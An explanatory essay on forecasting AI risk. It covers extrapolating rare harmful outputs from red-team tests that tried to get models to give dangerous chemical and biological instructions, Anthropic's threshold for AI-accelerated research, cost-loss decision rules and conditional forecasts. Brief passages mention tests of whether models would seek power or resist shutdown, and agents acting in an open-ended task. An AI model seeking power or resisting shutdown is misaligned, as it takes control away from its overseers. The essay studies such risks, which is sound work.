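Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, helps to estimate how bad those prompts will be. For many distributions, the largest values follow a regular pattern as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score,

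s = −ln(−ln p)

and find that the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of prompts expected after release. In terms of p, this means that each tenfold increase in prompts divides −ln p for the worst prompt by the same factor. Here is an invented case in which that factor is 2:

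| Number of prompts | −ln p for the worst prompt | Chance that it produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts once each would probably see nothing wrong, but the pattern in the probabilities would already indicate a serious problem at 100,000 prompts.

In one set of tests, Jones and colleagues tried to get Claude models to give instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes, forecasts of the worst prompt's probability missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler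 method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Jones and colleagues' method is still biased, though toward overestimates, which a developer would usually prefer.

The same approach worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down. But a model's answers may not match what it does when it can act, and the July agents were acting in a long, open-ended task.

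The method also assumes that prompts after release resemble those in the test, but real attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail. Jones and colleagues tested it only on increases in prompts of a thousandfold or less. Going from a thousand prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase, and the trend might stop being linear long before that. Their forecasts are single numbers, with no range to show this uncertainty.

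### Should such forecasts be probabilities at all?

Some critics think single probabilities hide how little anyone knows about these risks. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) makes the case with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and must estimate the chance that the next roll shows a star.

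- At least one side in six has a star, so the evidence in favour supports 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
- A third of the sides you have seen have a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable probability.
- Only two sides are certainly blank, so up to 4/6 could have stars. Lohn calls this Plausibility.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from ignorance. Once you have seen every side of the die, the gap closes, because you know the odds even though the roll is still random. Lohn argues that ignorance is a larger problem than randomness for AI catastrophes, and that a single number doesn't show it.

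He represents an expert's view by three numbers that add up to 1: confidence that a catastrophe will happen (C), confidence that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). The probability of a catastrophe is C/(C + N). An expert with C = 0.25 and N = 0.75 gives a 25% probability and claims to know everything relevant. One with C = 0.001 and N = 0.003 also gives 25%, but has almost no evidence either way.

Lohn uses this to reinterpret a study in which one group put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25% and a more sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Both groups could have had the same C, 0.0005, and disagreed only about the evidence against a catastrophe. He offers this as a mathematical possibility, because the study didn't collect the data needed to test it.

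The method has problems, some of which Lohn acknowledges. Suppose one expert is 15% confident of a catastrophe and another is 20% confident. If both assign the remainder to ignorance, the combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If they instead assign it to there being no catastrophe, one standard rule gives a Belief and a Plausibility of 4.2%, and another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. The analyst's choice of rule can therefore matter more than the experts' answers. Checking an expert's stated ignorance against outcomes is also no easier than checking their probability.

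A more basic objection is that someone who has to act still needs to weight the possibilities. Suppose a ticket costs $3 and pays $6 if the die shows a star. The ticket is worth $1 if the chance of a star is 1/6 and $4 if it is 4/6, so the range alone doesn't show whether to buy it. Anyone who buys it to make money is acting as if the chance were at least one half. Always preparing for the worst doesn't avoid the problem, because it puts all the weight on one end of the range. That rule would also justify expensive precautions against almost any poorly understood harm, since plausibility is high whenever ignorance is high.

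Lohn would keep using probabilities, but he wants policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence is that the harm will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers can show where more research would help. Seeing one more side of the die would narrow the gap between Belief and Plausibility from 3/6 to 2/6, whatever was on it. Sempere accepts that probabilities work badly when no one has thought of the right hypothesis, but suspects that alternatives such as scenario planning could be worse.

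The range around a forecast can also change which probability a decision should use. Righetti's range for today's yearly chance of an epidemic runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, with a median of 0.15%. If the distribution is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the high values pull the average up to about 0.35%. The average is the right figure for expected harm in the coming year because it weights each possible level of risk by its likelihood. A policymaker who used the median instead would underestimate the expected number of epidemics by more than half.

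## Acting on an uncertain estimate: Anthropic's threshold for faster progress

Anthropic has a written rule for what to do when AI starts to speed up its own development. In autumn 2026 the company had to apply it to an estimate almost exactly at the rule's threshold.

### The rule and what it requires

The rule is part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the version in force since 8 July, Anthropic can reach the threshold for automated AI research in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has three conditions:

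- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest that the company has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models.
- Automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or compute.
- Progress seems likely to accelerate even more if the trend continues.

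The second route matters because AI can greatly speed up research before it can do all of the work itself. METR thought Anthropic had overlooked this possibility in its February risk report.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double that rate, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year. If training compute still tripled, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold instead of threefold.

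Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to do ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, and test its models' alignment systematically. It also plans to become better at breaking its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try. It must report on all this and have at least one outside expert review the reports. Some of the work was finished early, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the goal for breaking safeguards as completed on 6 October.

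The policy requires a delay in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the threshold, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, strong evidence shows that every competitor at that level can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic's protections are weaker than theirs. The first would be hard to establish because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that leading American companies are a few months apart. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the choice to the company.

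### Seven readings in four months

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares Anthropic's statements about the threshold, including successive versions of its share-sale prospectus. The table adds the September figure, which Zvi reports, and two outside views.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Progress less than 2 times as fast |
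| September | Documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times as fast |
| 2 November | Prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | Plausibly crossed by 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra | Apparently already crossed |
| 9 November | Documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not met by this model, though Anthropic is uncertain |
| 10 November | Amended prospectus | Met |

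In the last of these, Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. It didn't name the future models or say how much acceleration it expected. The company had promised its own analysis within weeks, but two days after the filing Zinner could find no separate announcement of the decision.

Some of the disagreement came from evidence that outsiders couldn't see. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August report described a speed-up above 2 as plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the numbers in that version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned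 towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold in July. Models that finished training later raised the estimate.

Other differences come from the rule's wording. METR measured past progress, whereas the policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects. A company can therefore meet the threshold before any of its released models does, so the statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true. Anthropic had its own data throughout, so the change between 2 and 10 November probably came more from judgement than from new measurements.

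The estimate also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI. If that rate was 10% above METR's average, METR's figure for Anthropic's capabilities index falls from 1.9 to 1.7. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had causes other than AI, which is a reason to include that period in the baseline.

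The test of AI's contribution is easier to pass because AI doesn't have to double progress by itself. If the total rate had doubled, the factor of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues attributed to AI could be enough. Cotra concluded from METR's public findings that both the doubling and AI's contribution to it met the threshold.

The July revision also excluded cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, and AI keeps it at the old rate, then AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been. Anthropic wouldn't count this, because the overall trend might just continue. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

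### When is a probability high enough to act on?

Meteorologists have a simple answer for people who must decide before they know the weather. Suppose protection costs C and would prevent a loss of L, and the chance of the damaging weather is p. Someone who protects pays C whatever happens. Someone who doesn't will lose pL on average. Protection is therefore cheaper on average when C < pL, or

p > C/L

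Under the cost-loss rule, if heating an orchard for a night costs $2,000 and frost would destroy $10,000 of fruit, the owner should light the heaters whenever the chance of frost is above 20%. A neighbour with the same fruit at risk, but whose heaters cost $6,000, should wait until the chance is above 60%. To be useful to both owners, a forecast has to give the probability of frost rather than just "frost" or "no frost".

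Applying the rule to Anthropic requires a probability that its rate of progress has at least doubled. METR didn't publish one, but a rough figure can be read from its interval for the index, which was 1.5 to 2.8 around an estimate of 1.9. Treat the uncertainty as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 1.9. Its standard deviation is

(ln 2.8 − ln 1.5)/3.92 = 0.16

A factor of 2 is then (ln 2 − ln 1.9)/0.16 = 0.32 standard deviations above the centre, so the chance of a higher value is 37%. METR's overall judgement of "around twice" suggests a chance of about 50%.

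The next table sets L at 100 and assumes for now that the loss is certain if the rate has doubled and no one acts.

| C/L | Cost of acting | Expected loss without action, p = 37% | Expected loss without action, p = 50% | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 37 | 50 | Act |
| 0.2 | 20 | 37 | 50 | Act |
| 0.4 | 40 | 37 | 50 | Depends on p |
| 0.6 | 60 | 37 | 50 | Don't act |

The choice between 37% and 50% affects the decision only if C/L is between those values. Even when C/L is 0.4, someone who picks the wrong figure loses at most 10 on average. The baseline makes a bigger difference. If the policy's baseline is 10% higher than METR's, progress must reach 2.2 on METR's scale. The chance of that is 18%, so acting would no longer be worthwhile at a C/L of 0.2.

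The rule also suggests that Anthropic shouldn't tie all its precautions to one threshold. Keeping better logs is much less disruptive than delaying a model, so it makes sense at a much lower probability of faster progress.

### Where the cost-loss rule strains

Frost destroys an orchard owner's crop directly, but AI progress passing twice its old rate causes harm only if further steps follow, so the p in the rule should be the chance of the harm itself. If there is a 40% chance that the rate has doubled, and a 5% chance that a doubled rate leads to disaster without extra protection, the chance of disaster by this route is 2%. Protection is then worthwhile only if C/L is below 0.02. Progress at 1.95 times the old rate is also about as dangerous as progress at 2.05 times, so a full calculation would include both.

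Protection may also fail to prevent the loss. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Let e be the share of the loss that acting alone prevents. The rule becomes

p > C/(eL)

With a C/L of 0.05 and full protection (e = 1), a 5% chance of harm is enough to justify action. If e is 0.1, the chance must be 50%. If pausing alone makes matters worse, as Anthropic fears it might, e is negative and no probability is high enough. Much of the dispute over whether one company should slow down is about e, which METR's measurements do not capture.

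People also disagree about C. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $70.7 billion of purchases and leases falling due in the year to September 2027, almost all for computing and infrastructure. Six weeks of that is about $8 billion. This would overstate the computing wasted by a six-week delay in training, because the company would use most of the machines for something else, but it leaves out lost sales. Spending $8 billion to prevent a loss of $1 trillion would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of that loss by at least 0.8 percentage points. But the company would pay most of the cost and the rest of the world would suffer most of the loss, so they could disagree about whether to delay even if they used the same numbers.

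Irreversible losses cause a different problem. An orchard owner who follows the rule every winter will come out ahead on average, even after losing a few crops, but a catastrophe that ends human civilization leaves no chance to make up the loss. If L is that large, C/L is close to zero, and following the rule means acting at almost any probability above zero. The decision then depends on tiny probabilities that no one can check, as with the rare harms discussed earlier.

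Waiting for better evidence can be sensible when protection is expensive. Suppose there is a 50% chance that harm is on its way, and a perfect measurement will settle the matter in three months. If harm is on its way, let d be the chance that it arrives before the measurement. With L at 100, the expected cost of waiting is

0.5 × (100d + C(1 − d))

If C is 40, waiting is better than acting at once as long as d is below two thirds, but if C is 5, d has to be below about 5%.

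Measurements of actual progress arrive late and are far from perfect. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly, however long ago the risk began. In the prospectus of 2 November, Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. If the rate of progress has doubled, a three-month delay contains six months of progress at the old rate. This is a good reason for the policy to count expected progress, even though outsiders can't easily check an expectation.

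### Scenarios and triggers

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for several AI futures, including one in which general AI arrives within a few years, rather than plan around one date or probability. Defence planners similarly prepare for an attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. Governments could also decide in advance which events would make them change course. Two of the suggested triggers are AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

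Sarma and colleagues would tie security measures to tests of what AI can do, and would tie support for workers to observed effects on jobs. They would not delay investment in innovation for either kind of evidence.

This advice makes planning less sensitive to small changes in a forecast, but planners still need probabilities. A government can't prepare equally for everything, and calling a scenario "plausible" is a rough judgement of probability. Planners also need a way to detect each trigger. METR's current tasks are too short to show that AI can do several weeks of work, so a government that relied on them could miss the first trigger.

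Critics object that a company can always find a reason why a vague trigger hasn't been met, and there is some support for this in Anthropic's history. In 2023 the company promised to define its fourth level of safety measures, including tests to warn when that level was needed, before it had a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that when such a model arrived in May 2025, the policy contained the capability thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning tests. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the original promise.

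In February 2026 the company also dropped its pledge to stop training at a threshold unless it could be sure of safety. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive argued that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the new policy's basic design principle and thinks the change broke promises many people had relied on. A personal defence of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its commitments.

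Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends vagueness in early commitments more generally, comparing them to the first version of a product, which a company releases to find its faults. Because waiting for rigorous risk management could take decades, he wants critics to look at how often a company revises its rules and whether it settles the questions it left open. Anthropic does fairly well on this test, since it revised the definition of its research threshold in April and again in July, and the July change settled a real ambiguity. But it was revising its own rule as it approached the threshold. Its responsible scaling officer, who KSL notes is the co-founder Sam McCandlish, is responsible for interpreting the policy.

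In November the loose wording allowed Anthropic to act sooner. Under a rule that counted only observed progress, the company could have kept arguing about whether 1.97 was close enough to 2. More seriously, the policy doesn't specify how probable a doubling must be or when the company must decide. A better trigger might require an outside evaluator to publish the probability that progress has doubled every three months. Logging and security work could start at 10%, for example, and a delay in training at 50%. The evaluator could still be wrong, but no one could postpone action just by calling the evidence uncertain.

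### Forecasts that change what happens

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the October prospectus as a sign that Anthropic would not slow down alone.

A month later it did, at least briefly. On 30 November Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic also moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Amodei described the training delay as a precaution and wrote that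 no incident had prompted it.

Decisions like these are why modellers usually forecast what will happen if no one slows down. Without that condition, they would have to predict how governments and companies will react to the risks, and perhaps to the forecast itself. Readers who want an overall probability have to put the condition back. Suppose AI has a 70% chance of reaching some milestone by a given date without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and a slowdown is 40% likely. The overall chance is

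0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50

Someone who quotes the 70% as the chance of reaching the milestone has left out the possibility that people will act.

The condition also needs a definition. Lifland and colleagues made their 2027 forecasts on the assumption that no one would deliberately slow development by much, and it isn't obvious whether six weeks at one company counts. Forecasters should settle this before the deadline, because otherwise anyone whose predicted date passes without the event can blame a slowdown, however small.

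Sometimes no published probability can be right. Suppose a disaster has a 30% chance if the government does nothing and a 5% chance if it acts, and the government will act only if the published forecast is 20% or more. Any forecast of 20% or more then lowers the true chance to 5%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 30%, so no forecast can match the true chance.

Forecasters can avoid this by publishing both numbers, 30% without action and 5% with it. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for a related reason. A government that knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening knows little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. The cost-loss rule also uses the difference between the two forecasts. Here, action lowers the risk by 25 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than a quarter of the loss.

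If the government acts and no disaster follows, that is very weak evidence that the warning was false. The chance of no disaster was 95% if the warning was right and 100% if there was never any danger, so seeing no disaster should raise the odds that there was never any danger by only about 5%. If the government had done nothing, seeing no disaster would have raised those odds by 43%.

People can find better evidence while taking precautions. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and he thought the scale was typical of the industry. Those faults were real whether or not anyone would have exploited them. But the total doesn't show how many were serious enough to let someone steal a model, which is what a person judging the warning would most need to know.
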